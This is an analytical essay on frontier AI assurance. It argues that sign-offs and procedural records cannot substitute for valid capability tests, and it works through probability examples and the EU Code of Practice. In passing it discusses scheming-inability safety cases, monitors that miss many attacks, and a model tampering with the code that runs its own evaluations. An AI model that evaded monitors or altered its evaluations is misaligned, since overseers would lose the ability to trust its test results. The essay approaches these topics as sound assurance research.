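# Procedural records offered in place of measurement in frontier AI assurance

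## What an assurance file contains

Frontier AI assurance is the practice of justifying claims that a highly capable AI model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind base these claims partly on the model's test results and partly on records showing that qualified people followed a procedure and approved the outcome. A good assurance file needs both, so there is a problem when the tests are invalid or too narrow to support a claim about what the model can do and the developer offers the records instead.

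A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, able to write, program and reason across many subjects and, increasingly, to act through software tools. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers train such a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next fragment of text, and discover afterwards what it can do. Because nobody designs its abilities one by one, a developer who wants to know whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network has to run it to find out.

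### From a test score to a decision

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also serves as the company's public safety summary under the EU's Code of Practice, covers four areas of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It is concerned with large harms, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A *capability claim* is a statement about what a model can or cannot do. An *inability claim* is a capability claim that the model cannot do some dangerous thing, or cannot do it well enough to matter. Inability claims are useful to developers because a model that cannot do the dangerous thing needs fewer safeguards.

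A *threshold* is the level of capability at which a developer has said it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well. Anthropic has comparable thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers making known weapons, and CB-2 covers making novel ones.

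Before deployment, OpenAI runs a suite of tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The tests measure proxies for the real danger. A low score can help rule out that the model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. OpenAI then adds slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. In some cases where it could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. If too much risk remains even with safeguards, OpenAI does not deploy the model.

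The scores also depend on *elicitation*, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, repeated attempts or further training. A model that fails a hacking task with only a text box may pass it with a command line and ten tries. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and lists tests that draw out a model's full capabilities as one element they share. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's ability.

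Two recent decisions illustrate these steps. In November 2026, OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol both met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and the High threshold for biology and chemistry, and that only Astra met the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 capability but not CB-2, because the model still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model. Anthropic released it with expanded biological safeguards.

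Getting from a test score to a verdict takes judgement, sometimes a lot of it. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with teams of scientists, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model belongs below CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have put it above. A developer can base its judgement on anything it thinks relevant, including approvals.

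### The documents

An *assurance file* is everything a developer submits or publishes to justify a safety claim about a model. It is seldom a single document, and the names vary between companies.

The *system card* accompanies a model's release and describes the model, the tests and the safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its biology tests by the threshold they inform, High or Critical, with a further group of "informational" assessments. This helps a reviewer see which result should bear on which decision. Google splits this material between two documents, which for Gemini 4 Argon were a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, by thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

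A *risk report* assesses the overall danger from a developer's models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's standing safety policy, sets out what these reports must contain and how outsiders review them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a chapter on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) that contains capability claims, doubts and procedure. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is effectively an inability claim, though it is not labeled as one. The first limitation listed is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes. Some forty pages separate Claim 1 from the list of limitations and the separate account of the review that precedes internal use.

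A risk report may come with outside reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concerns the February 2026 report. For that review, Anthropic gave METR a version of the report with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of its own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

A *safety case* is an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to safety-critical industries, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) links their origin to disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. They are newer in AI, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) lists them among the processes OpenAI has recently introduced.

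### How a safety case joins claim, argument and evidence

Most safety cases for AI have three parts: claims, evidence and arguments. Lee and colleagues define a claim as a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model cannot perform X harmful capability", evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results, and an argument as the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The argument is easy to leave out, because a test result printed beneath a claim looks like support even if no one has explained the connection.

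*Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) gives a small example from conventional software. The top claim is that the system is correct. A subclaim that the developers have tested the system adequately supports it. The evidence for the subclaim is the test results and a description of how the developers chose the tests and how much the tests cover. Version records confirm that the software they tested is the software they shipped. Without those records, the results may belong to another program, and nobody can tell whether the testing was adequate without knowing how the developers chose the tests.

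Google DeepMind has published a safety case of this type for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The first premise is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, and the evidence is its performance on proxy tasks.

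A six-person outside team reviewed the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but found a weak point in the first branch. That branch relies on the premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and DeepMind labelled the evidence for this "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph of analogy with human employees. As a counterexample to the premise, they cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers with no stealth involved. A safety case can therefore name an activity as evidence while including very little of what that activity is supposed to produce.

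### Records and measurements

*Procedural records* are documents showing who did the work, what procedure they followed and who approved it. They contain sentences such as "Three senior researchers approved the protocol" and "The biosecurity team completed all 14 steps of the evaluation checklist." A *sign-off* is a recorded approval by a named person or committee.

A *measurement* is a result someone gets by giving tasks to the model, or to people using it, and scoring what happens. "The model solved 2 of 40 tasks" and "Novices with the model finished the plan in nine hours on average, and novices without it in eleven" both report measurements. These sentences could be wrong or misleading, but they describe the model, while the sentences about the protocol and the checklist describe the people who tested it.

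Safety engineers have long made a similar distinction. Hawkins separates risk arguments, which address the causes of harm in the system itself, from confidence arguments, which give reasons to trust the risk arguments, such as the sufficiency of a process or the competence of staff. A compelling case needs both, he writes, but most cases mix them, which makes the core argument hard to find.

Confidence evidence can do real work. Rushby describes it as indirect evidence that "vouches for" something else, such as a report of successful testing, and he puts numbers on one example. The claim C is that a program is correct, and the evidence E is that it passed its tests and a formal mathematical check. One way to weigh such evidence compares how probable it would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if the claim were false:

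(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

The value is 0 when the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and 1 when the evidence could only appear if the claim were true. In Rushby's example, the test results had a value of 0.49, which rose to 0.76 when he added an assessment that the program's specification was good enough to derive sound tests from. That assessment might be no more than expert opinion, and it raised the value only because there were test results for it to support.

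### Construct validity and coverage

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is said to measure. A written driving test has good construct validity for knowledge of the traffic rules and very little for the ability to park. A multiple-choice virology quiz may measure what a model knows, but it does not measure whether the model can talk a beginner through a laboratory procedure that keeps failing. The middle tier of OpenAI's scale for biological risk describes help given to a beginner, rather than what the model knows.

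*Coverage* is the share of the relevant tasks, conditions and attempts that the tests sample. Suppose a developer gives a model 40 hacking tasks, each short enough to finish in an hour, and allows one attempt at each. Even if the tasks involve real hacking, so the test has construct validity, the result doesn't show how the model would do over three weeks with a hundred attempts.

A low score is especially hard to interpret unless the testers also run a *positive control*, a case known to have the capability, to check that the test detects it. If a professional penetration tester also solves only 2 of the 40 tasks, the model's score of 2 is no evidence that it cannot hack.

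### The substitution

*The substitution* means offering procedural records as grounds for a claim about a model's capabilities when the measurements do not support that claim because they are absent, invalid or too narrow.

In an invented example, a file states that a model cannot give a novice meaningful help in producing a known pathogen. The only test is a virology quiz. The file also records that two virologists with 20 years' experience wrote the questions, the team followed the protocol without deviation, an outside adviser read the results and the safety committee approved the conclusion unanimously. It concludes "on this basis" that the model is below the threshold. Every statement about the people may be true, but the committee might have voted the same way even if the model could help a novice.

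Substituting procedural records for measurement differs from fabricating a score, which an investigator can expose by comparing the score with the logs. With procedural records, the logs will match. An investigator who verifies each signature will find nothing wrong and may become more confident in the capability claim, even though the signatures add no evidence for it.

Reporting procedure alongside sound results is also acceptable. Suppose the developer had watched enough novices attempt the laboratory work with and without the model, using proper elicitation, and then listed the same virologists and committee vote. The wording about procedure could be identical, but a reviewer could use it to judge how far to trust a result that already bears on the claim.

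Running a sound test carelessly is nearly the opposite of the substitution. The test has enough of the right tasks, but someone tested last month's version of the model, or a broken tool made half the attempts fail. Rushby lists the first problem, results that are not for exactly the software in question, as a standard way to defeat test evidence. Good procedural records would have revealed the mistake, and rerunning the test properly would fix it, but rerunning the virology quiz, however carefully, would not fix the substitution.

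### How it happens without bad faith

Ordinary work produces procedural records as a by-product. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before release. An internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may also review the decisions. Each review can produce minutes and an approval, regardless of the quality of the tests behind it. Records are also easy to check. A reviewer can confirm a name, a date and a signature in an afternoon without running the model. By contrast, the team that examined DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on it and still could not establish whether the "model" in the top claim included the tools and memory that a deployed system might have.

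Valid tests take longer to produce than procedural records, and for some claims nobody has one. Tests can also become less useful as models improve. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research have saturated, meaning models now score so near the top that the tests no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation exploratory, and notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A team with a release date and a claim to support may therefore have an approved protocol and well-qualified reviewers but no adequate test, so it documents the protocol and the reviewers.

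Writing the safety case after the system is finished adds to the pressure. Hawkins, drawing on criticisms by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, says developers who do this already expect the answer to be "safe" and look for material that confirms it. His main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and was "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise". He concluded that a case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss.

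## Which claims records can support and which need measurement

Assurance files often combine a claim about people and a claim about the model in one sentence, such as "Our biosecurity team rigorously evaluated the model and determined that it gives novices no meaningful help." A reviewer has to separate the two claims before judging them.

A simple way to tell whether records can support a claim is to suppose the claim is false and ask what would look different. If the safety committee never approved the release, honest minutes would contain no approval. If the model can in fact help a novice grow a pathogen, the minutes could still read the same, and the difference would show up in how novices perform with the model. The table sorts some typical claims this way.

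| Claim in the file | Kind of evidence | What would settle it | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An outside team ran the test in March." | Records | Run logs with names and dates, preferably from a system the team does not control | Whether the test was any good |
| "We tested the model we released." | Records | The same exact version identifier in the run log and the release record | How later updates behave |
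| "The testers followed the protocol." | Records | The protocol in force that day and a complete log of the run, including retries and errors | Whether the protocol suits the claim |
| "The safety committee approved the release." | Records | Dated minutes that list what the members had in front of them | What the members understood |
| "We kept our promise to test before every release." | Records | The promise as first published, the list of releases and a test run for each | Whether the tests could have found a problem |
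| "The model cannot break into a defended network." | Measurement | Scored attempts on realistic tasks, with strong elicitation | Tasks and conditions that nobody tried |
| "The model gives novices little help with a known pathogen." | Measurement | A comparison of novices working with and without the model | Users unlike those in the comparison |
| "The safeguard stops 99% of dangerous requests." | Measurement | Attacks on the safeguard, with the failures counted | Attacks that nobody thought of |
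| "Our test would detect a model above the threshold." | Measurement | Positive controls, with the misses counted | Capable models unlike the controls |

Records can show whether a developer kept a promise about its conduct, such as "We will test every model before release." Some promises are harder to check because they also contain a capability claim. Whether a developer kept the promise "We will not release a model above the threshold without stronger safeguards" depends on whether the model is actually above the threshold. Records can show that the developer followed the rule given its own assessment of the model. But if it wrongly judged the model to be below the threshold and released it without stronger safeguards, it broke the promise even though its records show compliance.

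It is also easy to mistake a claim about safeguards that needs measurement for one that records can support. A developer can have a monitor, often a second model, score the actions of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks through software tools) and flag the suspicious ones. Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, describes a release check that searches the log to see whether a named monitor scored every risky action. In an invented example, the monitor scored only one of a payments agent's three risky actions, skipping a money transfer and the deletion of a record, so the check blocked the release. If the monitor had scored all three, the run would have passed even if every score was wrong. Solozobov warns that coverage is not the same as accuracy, and cites a benchmark called MonitoringBench in which one monitor caught 94.9% of one set of attacks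 and only 60.3% of another, though the log could have been equally complete for both.

Developers can most easily overlook the last row of the table. They cannot learn how often a test misses a capable model by running the test on a new model, however many times, because nobody yet knows whether the new model is capable.

### What a complete log proves

Research on AI agents shows most clearly which claims records can support, because agents leave detailed logs that people want to use as proof. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example of an invented firm that states "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. Nobody can check the claim as worded. Zhao narrows it to the emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Under the narrower claim, a signed-in person must have approved a permission covering each email before it was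 sent, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment.

The agent, the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail each keep separate records. All three agree on one email, so that email complied. For another, the agent's log shows that someone clicked a confirmation in a chat window and the gateway's log shows the delivery, but the permission server has no matching permission. If the server's log is complete, this email alone contradicts the firm's claim.

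Approval records can show who approved what and when, to the second, and can prove the firm wrong. But according to Zhao, even a complete set of records cannot establish what the approver understood. A safety committee's minutes, for example, can prove that a vote took place without showing whether the members understood the results they were voting on.

Who writes the record also matters. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A cryptographic chain linking the entries, meant to expose tampering, flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. A signature shows that nobody has altered the entries since they were signed, but it cannot reveal an event that nobody entered. An evaluation team's own statement that it ran every planned attempt therefore deserves less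 trust than a log from a computing system the team does not control.

Zhao's central result is a short proof. Suppose a claim is true in one situation and false in another, but the records are identical in both. Any rule that uses only the records must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable". Zhao uses this to show that an agent's own log cannot prove that the agent took no unlogged action, but the proof also applies to claims about what a model can do. The testers' qualifications, the completed checklist and the minutes can be the same whether or not a model can talk a beginner through a laboratory procedure that keeps failing, so a claim that it can is undecidable from those documents alone.

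Even for claims about conduct, records may not be enough to show whether an agent followed a rule if the rule depends on the meaning of what the agent wrote. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer. The log may contain every word the agent wrote, but someone still has to judge whether those words could identify the customer. The paper lists as an open problem which rules of this kind can be checked mechanically from a log.

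Solozobov scores a log's completeness by checking for twelve items, including the exact model version, the prompts, the tools, the retries and errors, and the identity of the person or system that did the scoring. Each item earns 1 if present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the log's score is the average. In one invented example, an agent handles the same billing question twice with the same recorded success. The bare log scores 0.542 and fails the release check. The other log scores 0.667 and passes because it adds the exact model version, details of the scorer, a named monitor and the recorded scores, although the agent performs no better. Solozobov accepts this consequence and writes that a claim can be "reconstructable and false, or unreconstructable and true".

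The trial behind this method was small. Solozobov scored only four logs besides that pair, chose the twelve items alone and had not yet checked them against anyone else's judgement. However, the limit on what a complete log proves follows from what the score counts, so more logs would not remove it. A reviewer should worry that none of the three real logs identified the exact version of the model. Nobody had prepared those logs as release evidence, so this is no criticism of the people who shared them. But with logs like these, a developer could not prove even a procedural claim as simple as "We tested the model we released."

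A test that anyone can rerun has the same limit. Zhao reran a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, which tests rules meant to spot agents with more permissions than they need. The rerun reproduced the original output byte for byte. The combined rule scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. A rule that flags every agent scored 0.601, and did slightly better than the combined rule on two of the six sources. On another source, a rule that looked only at the order in which the configuration declared things got a perfect score. Although the record of this test is about as good as a record can be, Zhao concludes that none of it shows the rule will work in a new deployment.

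### The argument by premises

The argument for keeping the two kinds of claim apart has five steps:

1. Evidence supports a claim only if the evidence is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. Equally qualified people would have followed the same procedure and filed the same records whether or not the model had the dangerous capability.
3. So records of qualifications and procedure do not, on their own, support a claim about capability.
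4. Those records are likelier when the team ran its test properly than when it did not.
5. So they can support a capability claim only through a test result, by giving a reason to trust the result.

Step 1 is the comparison behind Rushby's formula for weighing evidence, and it applies to tests as much as to records. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* asks whether each set of test results is more likely if DeepMind's claim is true than if it is false. The reviewers answered in words such as "moderate" and "weak" because they thought the probabilities too subjective to publish. A test result, like a signature, can fail to support a claim. If a model would do badly on a test for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as clumsiness with the testing software, its low score is almost as likely when the claim is false as when it is true.

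Step 2 is the most open to challenge, because it is not true of every record. It holds best for whatever the team fixed before anyone saw a result, such as the staff list, the protocol and the protocol's approval. It also holds for a checklist that records only whether each step took place. It holds less well for what people wrote afterwards. If a model had astonished its testers by finishing a long intrusion, they would probably have called a meeting, added tests and argued, and some of this would be on file. A reviewer may therefore reasonably draw some reassurance from a complete file with no sign of alarm. But that reassurance depends on what the testers saw when they ran the model, so it can be no more reliable than the test itself.

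### Three objections

Evidence of staff experience bears indirectly on the model, because experienced staff are more likely to choose a valid test. For example, a virologist with 20 years of laboratory experience is more likely than a recent graduate to notice that a quiz is the wrong way to test whether a model can give practical help.

This is correct, and step 5 leaves room for it. Experience helps by improving the test, and a reviewer who has the test can look at the improvement directly. If the virologists designed a sound trial with novices, the file should contain it. If the file contains only the quiz, their experience did not lead to a better test, perhaps because there was no time or money for one, and citing that experience doesn't make the quiz a better test. Qualifications are most useful to a reader who cannot inspect the test, for instance because the developer has withheld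 questions that would help an attacker. Even then, their value depends on how well qualifications predict good tests, which has to be established from evidence beyond the CVs.

Another objection is that a sign-off given after seeing the results does depend on them. If the committee would have refused to approve a bad result, its approval is evidence that the result was good and, if the test was valid, that the model is safe.

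A committee's approval carries information about the model only because the committee saw results. Once readers have the results too, the approval adds only what the committee knew beyond them. If the results are secret, the approval is a summary that omits nearly all the detail, and its value depends on whether the committee ever refuses. A committee that approves everything gives readers no information, however carefully it reads. There are legitimate reasons for secrecy, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sensibly recommends that developers in these cases state that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted reviewers see it under controlled access. Those reviewers can then check the measurement behind the approval.

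The strongest objection is that expert judgement can itself be a measuring instrument. Suppose a panel of five experts reads transcripts of a model advising on laboratory work and predicts whether novices with that advice would succeed, and trials with novices later test those predictions. Suppose the panel predicted success in 36 of the 40 cases where the novices succeeded and in 2 of the 40 where they failed. This panel detects 90% of the dangerous cases and raises false alarms in 5% of the harmless ones. It would be odd to reject its judgement if we would accept software with the same error rates.

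So expert judgment can count as measurement if it meets the same conditions as any other test. The experts must have examined what this model does; reading the protocol is not enough. Someone must also have checked their accuracy on similar cases. Degrees and job titles can't replace that check, and neither can a unanimous vote, because people with the same training can all make the same mistake.

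### A worked calculation

The following example shows how much each improvement is worth. The inputs are illustrative and describe no real developer.

Before any testing, there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. If a test is valid and the team runs it correctly, it flags a dangerous model 90% of the time. Otherwise, it never flags a dangerous model. In either case, it wrongly flags 5% of safe models. There is a 50% chance that this test is valid and, independently, an 80% chance that the team ran it correctly.

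Among 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous. The test is both valid and correctly run 40% of the time (0.5 × 0.8), so it flags 108 of the dangerous models (36%) and gives the other 192 a reassuring result. Of the 700 safe models, 665 (95%) also get a reassuring result. Dangerous models therefore account for 192 of the 857 reassuring results, so a reassuring result lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to 22.4%.

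With v for the chance that the test is valid and e for the chance that the team executed it correctly, the general formula is:

risk = 0.3 × (1 − 0.9ve) / [0.3 × (1 − 0.9ve) + 0.7 × 0.95]

The developer could add excellent procedural records, which would raise the reader's confidence in the test's execution from 80% to 99%, or it could replace the test with one much more likely to be valid.

| Chance the test is valid | Chance the team ran it correctly | Risk after a reassuring result |
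|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 22.4% |
| 50% | 99% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 100% | 19.9% |
| 90% | 80% | 13.7% |
| 90% | 99% | 8.2% |

Near-perfect records lower the risk by 2.4 percentage points, and complete certainty about the test's execution would lower it by only another 0.1 points. Replacing the test with a better one lowers the risk by 8.7 points without any new records. Good records also help more once the better test is in place, when they lower the risk by a further 5.5 points, more than twice as much as with the original test.

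At the other extreme, if the test has no chance of being valid, e drops out of the formula and the records don't affect the estimated risk. That risk is then about 31%, slightly above the starting figure. The increase is an artifact of assuming that an invalid test sometimes flags a safe model but never flags a dangerous one.

Records can also provide evidence of a test's validity if experts reviewed its design. Suppose a panel approves 95% of valid tests and 60% of faulty ones. If half of all tests are valid, the panel approves 47.5 valid tests and 30 faulty ones out of every 100 it reviews, so its approval raises the chance of validity from 50% to 61%. With execution at 99%, the risk falls to 17.0%, which is 3 points lower than for the same file without the review but still well above 8.2%.

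Most of the panel's value comes from rejecting faulty tests. If it approved only 10% of faulty tests instead of 60%, its approval would raise the chance that a test is valid to about 90% and lower the risk to 8.0%. The members' qualifications might be the same in both cases, so a reviewer should ask how often the panel rejects faulty tests and whether anyone has measured this.

Suppose that in the same example a committee approves 95% of the time after a reassuring result and 20% of the time after a flag. If validity and execution are again 50% and 80%, a reader who sees only the approval should estimate the risk at 24.2%, while one who sees the reassuring result should estimate it at 22.4%. The approval is informative, consistent with the objection, but less informative than the result it replaces.

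The example's simplifications could favour either side. Real tests can be partly valid. A skilled team is probably better at both choosing and running a test, so evidence of skill might raise v and e together and be worth more than the table suggests. It might also be worth less, if impressive records lead readers to stop asking whether the test is valid.

### The case against relying on tests alone

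The argument so far has favored measurement, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* makes a serious case that test results alone cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm. It says that aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and medical devices never treat product testing as sufficient, and it describes four ways a case built only on tests can fail.

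One problem is poor control over versions. Developers keep updating frontier models between major releases, and results for one version can't be assumed to hold for the next unless somebody controls the changes and repeats the tests. The reviewers cite the CrowdStrike outage as an example of a bad update to a validated product, having already used it to challenge DeepMind's premise about human oversight.

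Without an independent check on the testing software, a low score may also reflect a fault in that software or tampering by the model. A model used inside the company could have access to the code that runs its evaluations.

The remaining two concern the organisation. A test score does not show that the company will keep up its oversight when a competitor is about to release something, so the reviewers want someone with the authority to veto. A score also does not show that the people producing the case are competent and free to report problems. The reviewers note that DeepMind's own paper advised readers to take its human baselines "with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". They would expect a proper check on competence to catch such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

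A more basic difficulty is that some claims cannot feasibly be tested. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) describes this problem in aircraft software. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to fail less than about once in a billion flying hours, but testing before release can generally demonstrate only a rate of one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 hours. The paper cites an estimate that demonstrating the required rate would take 114,155 years of testing. Because the aircraft had to fly without that evidence, the standards for such software turned to process, prescribing more objectives and more independent checking as the consequences of failure got worse. The reviewers of DeepMind's case apply the same reasoning to AI and argue that testing a system from the outside cannot establish such low failure rates.

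The fact that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion does not mean that records can. Some of the safest machines in the world rest partly on process evidence because of that limit, and it seems unfair to forbid AI developers the same approach, but the engineers who know this history best are uneasy about it. Rushby's *Scientific Certification* sums up the reasoning behind standards that rely on process evidence as "Because we cannot demonstrate how well we've done, we'll show how hard we've tried". Habli and colleagues find a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a required failure rate, and quote an earlier critic, Felix Redmill, who held that even a good process, carefully followed, does not necessarily deliver the intended level of safety.

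The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect. The figure of one failure in a billion hours describes how rarely a finished system fails in service. Capability thresholds mostly concern whether a model can do something at all, or help someone do it, and a trial with novices can provide useful evidence on that without being impractically long.

Habli and colleagues argue that a safety case needs both a product argument about the software's behaviour and process arguments for trusting the evidence, a division close to Hawkins's risk and confidence arguments. They illustrate this with an air-to-air missile that must not launch prematurely. The product argument relies on two safety interlocks built in different ways, so that a single fault is unlikely to defeat both. The evidence for an interlock includes tests of its behaviour. They support these tests with a process argument that the testers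 were qualified and independent of the designers, the test cases covered every defined safety requirement, and the team ran them on the final code and the intended hardware.

If any part of this process argument fails, passing every test may count for little, because unreliable tools, flawed methods or incompetent staff can produce results that look stronger than they are. An AI developer who publishes an impressive score without explaining how it was produced therefore gives readers little reason to rely on it.

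The worked calculation supports them here. Validity and execution enter the formula in the same way, and improving records looked less useful only because execution started at 80% and validity at 50%. With the two figures reversed, the risk after a reassuring result is again 22.4%, but raising execution from 50% to 90% reduces it to 13.7%, while perfecting the test's validity would reduce it only to 19.9%. A developer with a sound test and chaotic records should therefore fix the records first.

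The opposing case therefore shows, as the DeepMind reviewers intended, that a deployment decision needs more than test results, but not that records can replace a test in support of a capability claim. Version control and checks on the testing software affect whether a result is trustworthy, so they matter only when there is a result. Evidence about governance and staff competence can support claims about how the company is likely to behave, and a deployment decision depends on those too. A company with excellent governance but no valid test still doesn't know what its model can do, although it may be more willing to admit this and delay the release.

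Software engineers disagree about the right balance between records and measurement. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford argue in *On Software Certification* that software certification should focus on the product, as certification of a baby walker does by requiring precisely defined tests with measurable outcomes. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, observes that some people trust compliance with standards and others trust constructing a safety argument, and calls it sensible to combine them because the standards contain experience that a newly written argument may leave out. Habli and colleagues' rule for combining them is that the more a safety argument depends on a piece of evidence, the more rigorous the process behind that evidence should be. To apply this rule to an AI model, a developer first has to identify the test result its claim depends on.

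## What an audit or certificate has examined

An assurance file may include an outside approval, such as an auditor's opinion, a certificate or a rating. The examiner usually has less to gain from a release than the developer's own safety committee, which is a good reason to trust the findings. But the findings cover only what the examiner looked at, which may be just the developer's procedural records.

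Before relying on an approval, a reviewer needs to know what the examiner looked at (a company, a process or a particular version of a model), against which criteria, with what access and on what dates. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organisation's reviews of developers' risk assessments separately from its reports on models it has evaluated itself. A developer could truthfully write "METR has reviewed our work" after either, so a reviewer could not tell from that statement which kind of examination METR had done.

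### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, released in July 2025, has separate requirements for the tests and for the people who run them. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies sign it voluntarily. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page with the official text, explains that signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a minimum standard of practice. The Commission's English version is the better one to quote because the Code is official only in English. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is easier to search, but its translations are AI-generated.

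Appendix 3.1 of the chapter requires tests to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines these terms. A test has internal validity if its results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. It has external validity if the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

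A virology quiz could do well on two of these requirements. If it has enough questions, fair marking and no overlap with the training data, its scores may be accurate, and anyone with the questions can repeat it. It would still lack external validity for a claim about a model's ability to coach a novice through laboratory work. External validity is the closest requirement to construct validity, which has no entry in the glossary.

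Appendix 3.4 deals with the testers and their resources. The team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code lists three indicative qualifications:

- a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience
- having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or the equivalent if the field is new

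The team also needs enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Other parts of 3.4 affect the score more directly. For example, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

A developer could present compliance with 3.4 as compliance with 3.1, although the Code doesn't let a developer substitute one for the other. Here is an invented example: "In accordance with Appendix 3 of the Code, three virologists with doctorates, one of them the designer of a widely used benchmark, evaluated the model for 25 business days and found that it gives novices no meaningful help." Every detail about the team is relevant to 3.4. Citing the whole appendix suggests that the test also met 3.1, but the developer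 could have written the same sentence if the virologists had spent all 25 days running a quiz. Evidence for 3.1 would include the number of tasks, the uncertainty in the scores, the differences between the tasks and real laboratory work, and the outcome of any attempt to reproduce the result.

The Code does make the confusion easier in one respect, because some of its examples of evidence for 3.1 are themselves documents. Developers may show external validity by documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from the real world. A developer could accurately and thoroughly describe how a quiz differs from laboratory work, and the quiz would still be a poor proxy for it. Likewise, successful peer review may count as evidence of reproducibility even if no reviewer reran the test. The examples for internal validity are mostly better, and include adequate sample sizes, repeated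 runs under different conditions and close inspection of the model's outputs. A reviewer should treat each documented difference from the real world as a reason the result might not transfer, and look for evidence of how much it matters.

Some of the Code's terms can mislead. A "confirmed" model report has received the required approvals, but its findings have not necessarily been checked. Developers also run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, and these need not meet Appendix 3. If a file describes a test as "conducted under the Code", the reviewer should find out whether the test was part of the full assessment that developers must complete before putting a model on the market.

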